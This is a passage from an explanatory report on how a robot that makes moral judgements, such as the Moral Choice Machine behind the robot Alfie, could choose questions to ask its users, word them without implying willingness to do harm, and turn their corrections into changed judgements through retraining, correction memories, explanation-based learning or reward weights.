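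A robot therefore has to assume some structure that links its judgements. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how heavily simulated agents weigh each of a few named values, in a firefighting scenario and on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Finding a few weights should take far fewer questions than ordering a thousand actions, but the result will be wrong if people's judgements don't come from such weights. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, assumes less by letting the reward function take a flexible shape, and reports efficient learning in simulations and a user study.

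The time it takes to find a good question also matters in conversation. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that choosing the most informative comparison can be extremely slow, and proposes choosing several at once. Choosing in batches takes less time per question but may require more questions in total, because the robot can't use one answer to choose the next question in the same batch. This is probably worthwhile for a robot that would otherwise pause after every reply.

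A robot that chooses questions by information gain can also ask about differences that never affect what it does. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) instead choose questions to distinguish only between reward functions that lead to different behaviour. They report that this method outperformed ordinary information gain in an artificial environment, an assistive robotics task and a language-processing problem.

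For a moral robot, the benefit depends on what counts as behaviour. If behaviour means the robot's spoken reply, marrying a boyfriend and marrying a girlfriend would count as equivalent, since Alfie would probably give a neutral reply to both, and the robot would have no reason to ask about the difference. If behaviour means how the robot ranks actions, which Ellis and colleagues' method also allows, the two would count as different.

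### Errors that no candidate doubts

In BALD's worked example, two candidates that both predict 0.95 give an information gain of zero. The formula uses only the candidates' predictions, so the gain is zero whether those predictions are right or wrong. If both are 95% sure that a woman shouldn't become a plumber, the robot will ask about every action on which they differ but never about this one. The robot is therefore less likely to ask about a prejudice that the training text expresses more uniformly.

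Adding candidate models helps only if some of them lack the prejudice. Ten versions of a model trained on the same text will probably all share it, and models from different companies may too, since they learn from much of the same writing. Houlsby and colleagues' experiments suited BALD better because the models learned their task from the labels they requested. A model that began without moral opinions would be uncertain about women plumbers at first, so BALD would favour asking about them. A robot like Alfie, however, starts with opinions absorbed from text.

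Language models seem confident in many of their moral judgements. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. For 200 of the disputes, they asked each model 15 times and computed the entropy of its verdicts, scaled so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all five. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

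One dissenting verdict among 15 gives an entropy of about 0.15, the smallest possible value above zero. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, so all 15 of its verdicts must have agreed on at least 70% of the disputes. Uncertainty sampling based on repeated asking would give all of those disputes a value of zero and could not choose among them. The researchers used a setting that reduces the variety of a model's answers, so some of this agreement comes from the setting and not from the model's certainty.

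A verdict that stays the same when the question is repeated can still change when someone tells the story differently. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range that repeated asking produces by chance. Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%. In 37.9% of the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but flipped under a retelling.

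Asking a model the same question repeatedly is still useful, because the more a model's answers to a dispute varied, the more its verdict tended to flip when the wording changed. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. But a robot would probably measure uncertainty better by giving its model several wordings of each case and asking the user about those where the verdict changed. This would take computing time, but that matters less than the user's patience.

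Models may also be confident in cases where people are uncertain. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on decisions about allocating scarce resources, and found that models can look aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. It also cites earlier evidence that models are more decisive than people in moral dilemmas. If so, uncertainty sampling will miss many of the cases where users' views would be most informative. The models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study are more than a year old, and newer ones may differ in how certain they are.

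### Looking for confident errors

The easiest remedy to build is to have the robot choose some of its queries at random. Suppose one judgement in a hundred is a confident error and the robot picks every fifth query at random. Its users will then answer about 500 queries for each confident error found this way. That is too many for one household, but might be manageable for a museum or a company that pools the answers from many robots.

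Unlike queries chosen for their difficulty, random queries also give a fair estimate of how many judgements are wrong. But a reliable estimate takes many queries. If 3% of the judgements were wrong, a hundred random queries would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

A more direct method is to compare paired questions that differ only in the group they name, such as "Should I marry my boyfriend?" and "Should I marry my girlfriend?". The robot can compute both scores without the user's help, then ask the user about the pairs with the largest gaps. This method doesn't depend on the robot's confidence in either judgement, because the robot can detect a gap between 0.95 and 0.60 even though both scores are on the same side of the decision threshold.

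Someone has to supply the list of groups and the words for them, and a prejudice against a group that isn't on the list will go unnoticed. Small gaps between groups can also be noise. In Schramowski and colleagues' rankings, divorcing a husband came ten places above divorcing a wife in books from 1510 to 1699, but six places below it in eighteenth-century books.

Judging by the Reddit study, about 75 verdicts in a thousand would flip even if changing the group named mattered no more than changing the weather. These flips would be false alarms, so the robot should average over several wordings before it asks a user about a gap between groups.

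Some real gaps are also justified. A robot should answer differently about serving whisky to an adult and to a child, so a user has to say which gaps are unfair. Paired questions also miss errors that affect every group alike. For example, they would not reveal a problem with the Moral Choice Machine's low scores for marrying a man and marrying a woman, because the two scores are almost equal.

Machine-learning researchers call errors made with high confidence "unknown unknowns". A robot could search for them by sorting its confident judgements into groups of similar cases and asking about a few from each group. Suppose it has a thousand such judgements in 20 groups of 50, and a prejudice makes 40 of the judgements in one group wrong. Asking about two random judgements per group would take 40 queries and miss the prejudice about 4% of the time, whereas 40 random queries from the whole thousand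 would miss it about 19% of the time. If a query revealed an error, the robot could ask more questions about that group.

This works only if the groups match the prejudice. If the 40 wrong judgements were spread evenly over all 20 groups, sorting would barely help. Another approach is to invite people to look for answers that the robot gives with high confidence but that they are sure are wrong. People are good at this and often enjoy it, but they will mostly find prejudices they already know about.

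A designer can also add a fairness constraint to the selection rule. The simplest is a quota. With 20 queries and five groups of people to protect, the robot might have to use at least four queries on judgements about each group, even if the model is already confident about those judgements. A more complex constraint adds a second term to the value of a query, so the robot favours questions whose answers would both inform the model and reduce the gaps in its treatment of the groups. The designer then has to decide how much information to give up for a given reduction in those gaps.

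The designer also has to decide which differences are unfair, which can be the hardest part. In Azeem and colleagues' rescue task, for example, a constraint requiring equal priority would have made the robot use up its users' answers on removing a pattern that the researchers thought mostly good. No published study seems to have tried such constraints on a robot's moral judgements, so it isn't known how many extra questions they would take.

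## How the question is put and what asking does to the user

After choosing a judgement to ask about, the robot has to turn it into a question. The wording determines how much the robot can learn from the answer and how much work the user has to do. It can also affect the user's own views, because some questions suggest that the robot is willing to do something it should refuse.

### One judgement, five questions

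Suppose a robot in a careers office judges that it is fine to recommend a plumbing apprenticeship to a young man, but not to a young woman. It could ask about this invented judgement in five ways:

| Form | The robot's question | What an answer teaches the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | "I wouldn't recommend plumbing to a young woman. Do you agree?" | Whether this one judgement is right |
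| Choose between two cases | "Is plumbing a better recommendation for a young man, for a young woman, or equally good for both?" | How the two cases rank |
| Show me | "A young woman asks me about apprenticeships. What would you tell her?" | One example of a good reply |
| Which feature matters | "When I recommend a trade, should it matter whether the person is a man or a woman?" | Whether to use a person's sex in any such judgement |
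| Open question | "What should I consider when I recommend a trade?" | Whatever the user happens to think of |

A user who disagrees with the robot about plumbing corrects one judgement but doesn't explain why it was wrong. If the office offers fifty trades and the robot makes the same mistake about all of them, the user might have to disagree fifty times. Asking whether sex should matter could settle all fifty at once, but the answer can be too broad. If a user says that sex should never matter, a robot that takes this literally won't point women towards a scheme that exists to recruit them.

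In the comparison, "equally good for both" is the answer that exposes the bias, so a robot that forced a choice would miss it. Asking the user for a model reply produces more detail, but the robot can't tell which parts of the reply matter, or whether the user would have said the same to a man. The open question is probably the worst way to find this bias, because people rarely list the things that shouldn't matter, and most wouldn't suspect that the robot was taking sex into account.

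### Which questions people ask and answer easily

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three of these forms on physical skills. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right, in effect asking the user to agree or disagree. In a demonstration query, it asks the user to show it what to do. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether a bottle has to start upright.

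In the first part of the study, which examined how people ask questions, twelve participants watched videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like the layers of a sandwich. They then questioned the experimenter before trying the tasks themselves. Each participant asked about 41 questions in a session of about 25 minutes. On average, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. Most questions could be answered yes or no.

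In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and answered two scripted questions about each skill. Thirteen of them ranked the feature queries as the smartest. Ten found the label queries easiest to answer and five the feature queries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, people took about 3 seconds to answer a label query, 24 seconds to give a demonstration and 7 seconds to answer a feature query, or 4 seconds excluding cases in which they had trouble understanding the question.

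Simon asked only one kind of question about each skill, so people's rankings of the questions may partly reflect the skills, such as those involving cereal or soft drinks. Their comments are at least as useful as the rankings. One participant couldn't give a yes or no because "it depended". Another said yes, then explained in the questionnaire that this would work only for a full box of cereal. Moral answers often have conditions like this, and a robot that records only the yes will learn the rule without the condition.

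In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people by text for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. Of the 388 participants, 121 took part in the experiment on when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked one group to judge cases it had invented, asked another yes-or-no questions and asked a third open questions. A fourth group described their views in writing without being interviewed.

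GPT-4 predicted people's moral judgements better after any of the three kinds of interview than with no information about the person. No kind of interview was reliably better than the written description, but each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Across the study's three topics, people generally found it less demanding to judge cases or answer yes-or-no questions than to write a description. They also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On the ethics of stealing bread, their average rating of how well they had covered the topic fell from 5.4 to 4.8 out of 7 once they saw the test cases.

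This suggests that a robot should follow a general question with concrete cases. If a user says that sex shouldn't matter, the robot could ask about the scheme to recruit women and learn the exception before it applies the rule.

Cakmak and Thomaz point out that feature queries are also the hardest to generate automatically in a form that people understand. This is especially true for a robot like Alfie, because none of the numbers in a sentence embedding is labelled "sex". The software could find the feature indirectly by comparing its scores for paired questions about men and women. If the scores keep differing, it could ask the user whether sex should matter.

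### When a question implies willingness

Suppose someone tells a robot to run over Sean, and the robot asks which Sean. The question suggests that the robot is willing to run over one of them, even if it would refuse to run over either. People normally assume that the answer to a question will affect what happens next, and here the answer wouldn't matter if the robot were going to refuse anyway.

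The example comes from Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*. They explain that robots make this mistake because their software typically asks for clarification as soon as it finds two possible meanings, before it has considered whether the action is acceptable.

In a test of the effect on people, 60 participants imagined a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). One group then read an exchange in which they told the robot to destroy the computer and it asked whether they meant the one on the left or the right. The other group read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Everyone then gave the ratings again.

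Ratings rose more in the group that read about destroying the computer. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. It was about 107 for participants' own views and about 9,400 for what they thought the robot believed. Values above 100 are usually considered decisive.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated the experiment with ten-second videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. A person told Pepper either to inspect the computer or to knock it over, and Pepper asked which computer they meant. The analysis covered 29 people in each group. Before watching, they rated the permissibility of knocking over a computer at about 2 out of 7. The increase from their own earlier ratings was about one standard deviation larger in the "knock over" group (plausible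 range 0.5 to 1.6), which is a large effect for such a short video.

It is less clear that the video weakened a moral norm. Participants rated what the robot is allowed to do, and nobody measured whether they became more careless with computers themselves. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that people may have inferred that these computers weren't important. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. Finally, the person in the video asked for the computer to be knocked over, and this request may have raised the ratings whatever Pepper said.

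### Checking each meaning before asking

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, change the order of the steps. When a command is ambiguous, their software simulates carrying out each possible meaning in a copy of its model of the world. It rules out any meaning that would involve a forbidden action or state, or that the robot couldn't carry out. What the robot says depends on how many meanings are left:

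- If several are left, it asks the person to choose among those and leaves out the rest.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts on the task.
- If none is left, it explains why it can't do any of them.

Suppose a person asks for "the vase" when there are two, and the robot isn't allowed to pick up the fragile one. The robot says it assumes the person wants the plastic vase, explains that it can't get the fragile one, and goes to fetch the plastic one.

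They tested the change on 80 people, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a person alone in an office decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible (Bayes factor of about 19). They were also much more likely to think the robot would consider the theft wrong (Bayes factor of about 12,900), and they rated the robot as more intelligent.

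The request was the same in both videos, so the difference in ratings probably came from Pepper's reply. This partly answers the objection that the request caused the effect in the earlier experiments. But participants gave no ratings before the video, so the result can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it.

The check also depends on how the robot makes moral judgements. In these tests, it used a short list of forbidden things. If it used the Moral Choice Machine's scores instead, a robot told to torture the prisoner might judge the action acceptable and ask only which prisoner the user meant.

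The check works better when a robot wrongly forbids something. If the careers robot refuses to recommend plumbing to a woman and gives its reason, the user hears the prejudice and can object. Adding "Is that right?" would turn the refusal into a question, without suggesting that the robot is willing to do anything harmful.

### Asking about morals without suggesting an answer

Questions meant to correct a robot's morals are probably safer than the ones Pepper asked. A robot that asks "Do you agree that stealing is wrong?" is asking about the norm, whereas one that asks "the green box or the red one?" takes the theft for granted. Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions changed people's judgements. In each test case, a similar share of people approved whether they had answered questions or written a description. But only 30 people wrote descriptions about stealing bread, so a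 small shift could have gone unnoticed.

Some requests for correction imply that the robot will take a bad action, especially those that ask the user to compare actions. "Which of these two visitors should I search?" implies that the robot will search one of them. A robot that asks for a comparison should therefore offer "neither" as an answer, or ask which action is worse.

Asking neutrally is also difficult when the norm shouldn't be in doubt. A robot that used uncertainty sampling with the Moral Choice Machine's scores would soon ask whether it is okay to torture prisoners. Asking neutrally would make torture sound like an open issue, but if the robot described its score as a probable mistake, it would be telling the user what to say. For norms this clear, the designers should probably correct the score themselves instead of having the robot ask the user.

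Alfie's usual question is leading in a different way, because the robot gives its own answer first. People tend to agree with a statement put to them, partly out of politeness, and some may adopt the robot's opinion. Suppose 60 out of 100 users think the robot is wrong, but a third of them say they agree with it. The robot will record 60 agreements and 40 disagreements, so a judgement that most users reject will seem to have majority support.

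A small change in wording can also pressure users to agree. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people who ended a question with "right?" strongly expected a yes. They suggest that robots could use the form of a question to show how confident they are. This makes sense for pouring cereal, where the user can see a spill, but it could discourage users from correcting a moral error when the robot sounds confident.

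In training mode, a robot can avoid most of this by asking for the user's view before giving its own. It could also ask half its users whether an action is okay and the other half whether it is wrong. If the approval rate differs between the two groups, the wording has influenced the answers. Asking first is harder in ordinary conversation, where the user has just asked the robot what it thinks and will expect a reply.

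### How many questions people will put up with

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people thought a robot was more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions than when it learned passively. But Cakmak and Thomaz report from earlier work that people don't enjoy constant questions. Teachers sometimes ignored the robot's questions, particularly those they thought were bad.

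The second problem may matter more for moral correction, because the missing answers won't be a random sample. Users will probably skip questions that seem silly, such as whether it is okay to go to school, and questions that embarrass them. The robot may then get few answers about sex or religion, topics on which it could have serious prejudices.

Even willing users can't answer many questions without changing how they use the robot. Suppose a household asks its robot 20 moral questions a day, which is a lot, and the robot asks for feedback on one in ten. At two answers a day, the 500 queries needed to find one rare confident error in the earlier example would take more than eight months. Asking more often would be faster, but it would also interrupt people more and probably lead them to ignore more questions.

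*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, by Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and suggests that the timing of feedback matters more than the amount. It discusses a 2024 experiment by Hou and colleagues in which people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything took longer and reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned and requested examples along the way. The review also found that when robots repeatedly ask people to choose between options, the answers are consistent but can express less than spoken or written feedback.

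The review supports asking when an answer would be useful. A robot could ask about a judgement just after the user raises the subject, while the user is already thinking about it, and save unrelated questions for training mode. However, the review isn't a systematic survey, since all 20 studies come from the reference list of one earlier paper, and it covers robot teaching in general rather than moral teaching.

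### Whether users know that they are teaching

People are also poor judges of whether a robot is learning from them. In several of the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, the robot learned nothing during the lesson. Its gaze and scripted reactions still convinced people that it was adapting, so they exaggerated their movements or changed their timing to help it, which had no effect on what it did later.

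Alfie's users could easily make the same mistake, because the robot stores a disagreement but doesn't learn from it straight away. Some users will ask the same question again, hear the same answer and conclude that correcting the robot is pointless. Others won't check, and will believe they have fixed the problem. The robot could prevent both misunderstandings by telling users that it has saved their correction and that its judgements won't change until the next update.

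Users can also make the opposite mistake and teach a robot without realising it. A museum visitor may take "Do you agree?" for small talk, unaware that the answer could change what the robot tells other people. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that telling users and asking for their consent is enough. They argue that a robot with a face and a voice triggers social instincts that people may be unable to resist, even when they know they are talking to a machine.

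Their paper is a legal and ethical analysis, so its evidence comes from experiments by other researchers. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by adapting its script to their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first sharing its own "secrets". Children have also told robots secrets that they wouldn't tell an adult. None of these experiments involved correcting a robot's moral judgements, but a robot head that displays emotions while it asks personal questions could well have a similar effect.

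Answers to moral questions can be sensitive even when the questions sound harmless. A user's answer about marrying a girlfriend or going to church may reveal something about their sexuality or religion. Li and colleagues add that small amounts of information about a person can sometimes predict much broader characteristics, so a few weeks of answers might reveal more than the user intended.

Before a robot asks its first question, it should explain that the answers may change its judgements, whether this will affect other users and how long it will keep the answers. Users should also be able to talk to it without teaching it. If someone declines to answer, the robot shouldn't look sad, because many people would then answer just to cheer it up.

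## Turning a correction into a changed judgement

Suppose a robot advises a boy against becoming a nurse, and a user replies, "A nurse need not be a woman." The robot now has a correction, but the sentence leaves open how far it should reach. The user may want the robot to change this one answer, to stop treating nursing as a woman's job, or to stop linking any job with one sex. Which of these happens depends largely on how the system learns from the correction. There are four main ways to do it:

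| Method | What changes | What the correction can affect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The model's parameters | Any answer | Restore the old parameters, or train again without the correction |
| Store it in a correction memory | The text the model receives along with a question | Answers to similar questions | Delete the entry |
| Correct the explanation | The training data or the training goal, and through them the parameters | Judgements that relied on the rejected feature | Remove the correction and train again |
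| Adjust a reward function | The weight of a feature | Every decision that involves the feature | Restore the old weight |

### Retraining the model

Alfie's developers planned to retrain it on the disagreements it had stored. According to *Alfie*, the Moral Choice Machine is hard or even impossible to correct directly because it learns from unlabelled text. The same parameters produce every judgement, so there is no separate entry for nurses that an engineer could edit.

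Training on the user's one sentence would probably change little except the answer to that sentence. Training on many variations of it would change more answers, possibly including answers to questions the user never had in mind. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *RLVF*, using 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B. In one example, a user wants only code in answers to Python coding questions, but the model should still use words to explain whether Python or Julia is more popular.

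The researchers scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (1 is best) and how much its answers changed where the feedback didn't apply (0 is best).

| Method | Follows relevant feedback | Changes other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in every prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Also have the model reason about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Train on preferred answers to relevant questions only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
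| Train on relevant and irrelevant questions (C3PO) | 0.563 | 0.150 |

In C3PO, the researchers' own method, GPT-4 writes some questions to which the feedback applies and others to which it only seems to apply. The researchers add unrelated questions from an existing collection, then train the model to prefer revised answers to the relevant questions and keep its old answers to the rest. For the nurse correction, a relevant question might be about a boy who wants to study nursing. A question that only seems relevant might be about a patient who wants a female nurse to wash her, a wish most people would want the robot to respect.

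C3PO had the best balance of the methods tested. However, much of the feedback was about style, such as using more metaphors, and GPT-4 judged most of the answers. Moral corrections may be harder because people can disagree about where a correction applies.

Retraining is usually difficult to undo, since later corrections build on the same weights. Stephan and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the changes for each piece of feedback in a small, separate set of weights. When they added two such sets to the model, it followed both pieces of feedback about as well as it had each alone. An engineer could presumably remove a correction by leaving out its set. However, the researchers tested only ten pairs, and a robot might collect thousands of corrections.

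### Storing the correction in a memory

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Revision Transformers*, leave the model's parameters alone and store the corrections outside it. Two of Alfie's developers, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting, worked on the project. Their system, the Revision Transformer, answers a question in five steps:

1. It turns the question into an embedding.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and that of each stored correction.
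3. It keeps the corrections with a similarity above 0.875 and puts the closest one in front of the question, as an example question with its answer.
4. The language model reads the combined text and answers.
5. If no correction was similar enough, the system tells the user and asks for one. It also asks for a correction if the answer was wrong.

Suppose the memory contains "Must a nurse be a woman? No." If someone asks whether a boy can become a nurse, the model will probably read this entry before it answers. If someone asks whether a boy can become a receptionist, the entry may not be similar enough to the question to be retrieved, even though the prejudice is the same.

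Friedrich and colleagues illustrate the effect of similarity with the statement that aircraft pollute the environment. The statement has a similarity of 0.94 to the question of whether aircraft pollute and 0.90 to the question of whether they are bad for the environment. In both cases, adding it changed the model's answer from wrong to right. Its similarity to a question about the fastest way to New York is only 0.69. When the researchers added it anyway, the model still correctly recommended flying.

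The main test used the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgements from earlier datasets. A language model called T0 agreed or disagreed with moral statements, and the researchers counted how often its answers matched the collection's labels.

| Stored corrections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 398,468 | 86% |
| 29,825 | 86% |
| 32,912 | 91% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so T0 did poorly without the memory and much better with it. The memory also worked with other models. The 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open language model, scored 82% with a memory, while the 176-billion-parameter version scored 71% without one. For a robot's owner, adding a memory is much cheaper than running a model almost sixty times as large.

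No real user took part, though. The researchers simulated the corrections with labelled data from the same collection as the test questions. The result with 29,825 entries does not show that a small number of corrections is enough. The researchers started with all 398,468 entries and kept those that helped the model answer a separate set of validation questions correctly. They needed the full collection and the right answers to the validation questions to do this, and a new robot would have neither. The household in the earlier example, which answered two questions a day, would also need about 41 years to supply 29,825 corrections.

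The last step, from 86% to 91%, is a better model of how people might use the system. About 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions had no sufficiently similar entry. The researchers added 3,087 validation questions that the system could not yet answer correctly, much as a user might correct a robot's mistakes. The gain means about 2,000 more right answers on the test, so these corrections were very efficient. Real corrections would probably be less efficient, because what users mention won't match future questions as closely as two parts of one dataset do.

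A change in accuracy is also a net result. A gain of 23 points could mean that the memory fixed 23% of the answers and damaged none, or that it fixed 30% and damaged 7%. The gain doesn't measure whether the model treats men and women more equally either. Finding that out would require comparing its answers to paired questions before and after the corrections.

The memory has an advantage over uncertainty sampling because the system asks for help when it finds no similar correction, however confident the language model is, so it can ask about some confident errors. But once the memory contains a similar entry, the system stops asking unless the user objects, even if that entry doesn't settle the new question.

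Corrections in the memory are easy to undo, because users can read, change or delete each entry. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that different cultural groups could each have their own memory on top of a shared model. This would suit judgements on which communities reasonably differ.

A weakness is that similarity mostly measures a sentence's topic, not its stance. If someone changed the entry to "Must a nurse be a woman? Yes," the system would probably retrieve it for the same questions as before. The method also needs a model that can read and apply the correction. Alfie only compares sentence embeddings, so putting a correction in front of a question could change the question's score unpredictably. A simpler option for Alfie would be to replace the score with a stored answer when its entry is very similar to the question.

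### Correcting the reason for a judgement

A robot can give an acceptable answer for a bad reason, and a user who hears only the answer sees nothing to correct. For example, a robot might approve when a user says, "My sister wants to become a nurse," but only because of the word "sister".

Explanatory interactive learning addresses this by having the system show its reasons. Alfie's developers named it as the next step for the robot. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed the method. The system chooses a case, predicts the answer and shows the user its prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the explanation that shouldn't matter.

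The program CAIPI gets its explanations from a tool called LIME. LIME makes many altered versions of the input, for example by leaving out words, and records how the model's prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions on these versions. The words with the largest weights form the explanation.

If the user rejects "sister", CAIPI can create copies of the sentence that replace the word with "brother" or "friend". It gives every copy the same answer as the original, adds the copies to the training data and trains the model again. The model can then no longer fit all the examples by relying on "sister". If the user rejects two words and CAIPI makes three copies for each, one correction produces six new training examples.

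A related method leaves the examples as they are and changes the goal of the training. In simplified form, the program minimises:

loss = errors in the answers + λ × (sensitivity to rejected features)² + a penalty on large parameters

Sensitivity here means how much the prediction would change if the feature changed slightly. The number λ sets how strongly training penalises reliance on the feature the user rejected. The correction has no effect if λ is zero, while a very large λ may stop the model from using the feature but make more of its answers wrong.

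Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing. They added a small patch to each picture. The patch's shade indicated the type of clothing during training but was random in the test. Without corrections, the model relied on the patch and got 48% of the test pictures right. One counterexample per training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. The corrections were simulated and perfect, and covered every training picture, so these results are close to a best case.

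In another test, corrections had little effect on a model poorly suited to the rule they were meant to teach, but a clear effect on a similar model that favoured simple rules. A user could therefore give the right correction and see no improvement because the model is poorly suited to the rule.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the method to a real scientific problem, detecting disease in sugar beet leaves. Their network was 99% accurate, but it identified diseased samples largely from the gel under the leaf. A plant physiologist decided that the background should never affect the classification, and the researchers penalised the network for relying on it. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the network now based its classifications on the leaf.

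The researchers then replaced the background with other values, so that it no longer revealed the answer. With one kind of replacement, the original network scored 50% and the corrected one 82%. With another, the scores were 81% and 87%. These gains justified the small loss on the original images. The researchers couldn't get the network to ignore the background completely in ordinary colour photographs, which contain less information than the special images used in this test.

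A moral correction might produce a similar drop in accuracy. If the labels come from people who think nursing is for women, a robot that stops considering sex will match those labels less often. Its developers could wrongly conclude that the correction failed.

The physiologist's single decision about the background also applied to every image. "A person's sex shouldn't matter when you recommend a job" would likewise apply to every job recommendation. But a person's sex is harder to locate in a sentence than the background is in a photograph. Names, pronouns and words such as "girlfriend" can all reveal it, so a model could stop relying on "sister" and still rely on "Anna".

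The method also assumes that the explanation accurately describes what the model relied on. If it doesn't, the user may correct a reason that had no effect on the judgement. Explanations seem to help people notice problems. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when explanations converged on the right rule and fell to 12% when they didn't. The students only watched, so the study didn't measure how well people correct explanations.

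Researchers have since developed many other ways for users to edit and debug models through explanations. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews them. A trial on moral judgements would still have to test whether ordinary users can recognise a bad reason when a robot says it aloud.

### Adjusting a learned reward function

If a robot uses a reward function with a separate weight for each feature, it can learn from the nurse correction by changing a few numbers. Suppose it has one nursing place to recommend and scores each student as follows:

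score = 1 × interest in nursing + 0.5 × fit with the stereotype

A man has an interest of 0.6 and a stereotype fit of 0, so he scores 0.6. A woman has an interest of 0.3 and a stereotype fit of 1, so she scores 0.8. The robot recommends the woman, and the user says it should have recommended the man.

Setting the stereotype's weight to 0 or doubling the weight of interest would fix the decision. Doubling the weight of interest would give the man a score of 1.2 and the woman 1.1, which would satisfy the user but leave the prejudice in place. To distinguish between the two repairs, the robot could ask about a man and a woman with equal interest. If the user says they are equally suitable, the stereotype's weight has to be 0.

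Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues discuss the general form of this problem, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In their simulated road network, correlations between the values made it harder to learn how much weight an agent gave to each. The same could happen with nursing if most of the interested students in the robot's examples were women. Their method learns what each value means in a given setting as well as its weight, and a prejudice can lie in that meaning. If the robot's measure of "interest" is lower for men, setting the stereotype's weight to zero won't make the recommendations fair.

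When the prejudice has its own weight, this method gives the user the most control over how far a correction spreads. A single change affects every recommendation that uses the weight, and an engineer can reverse it by restoring the old number. But if the robot estimates its weights from all the answers it has received, someone also has to delete the correction from those answers, or the next estimate will reapply it.

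### Testing how far a correction spreads

After the nurse correction, a robot's developers could test it with questions like these:

| Test question | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Is it okay to assume that a nurse is a woman? | The robot answers no |
| Should my son become a nurse? | The answer matches the one for a daughter |
| Should my son become a receptionist? | The answers match if the user meant jobs in general |
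| May a patient ask for a female nurse? | The answer stays the same |
| Should I kill someone? | The answer stays the same |

A correction memory would probably do well on the first two questions and the last, but it might fail to extend the correction to the receptionist. The robot could reduce this problem by asking the user whether the correction also applies to a few other jobs and storing the answers.

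The patient's request is harder because it closely resembles the correction. A higher similarity threshold could exclude it, but would also exclude many questions to which the correction does apply. Without a higher threshold, the model would have to recognise the exception itself, and Stephan and colleagues' results suggest that models are bad at this. They prompted Mistral to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but it still changed many other answers.

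*COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a memory that stores each correction with the conditions for using it. Its example is a database query for people aged "at least 18", which has to include those who are exactly 18. A later query for people strictly over 18 doesn't meet the condition for that correction, so it can remain unchanged. A separate program chooses which correction to use, if any. A robot could store a similar condition for patients who want a female nurse, but someone would have to think of the exception first. Moral corrections also lack the automatic check that a database can provide for corrected queries.

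No published study seems to have compared all four methods on the same moral correction, so for now any ranking of them depends on tests with clothing, plants, writing style and simulated users.

### Whether current models act on corrections and keep them

Newer language models can read a correction in ordinary language and revise their answers without retraining. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how well models do this when coding, following instructions and applying specialist knowledge. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions by several recent models as dealing with all of the feedback (44%), some of it (34%) or none of it (22%). Some revisions that dealt with all of the feedback still failed because they broke something that had been right.

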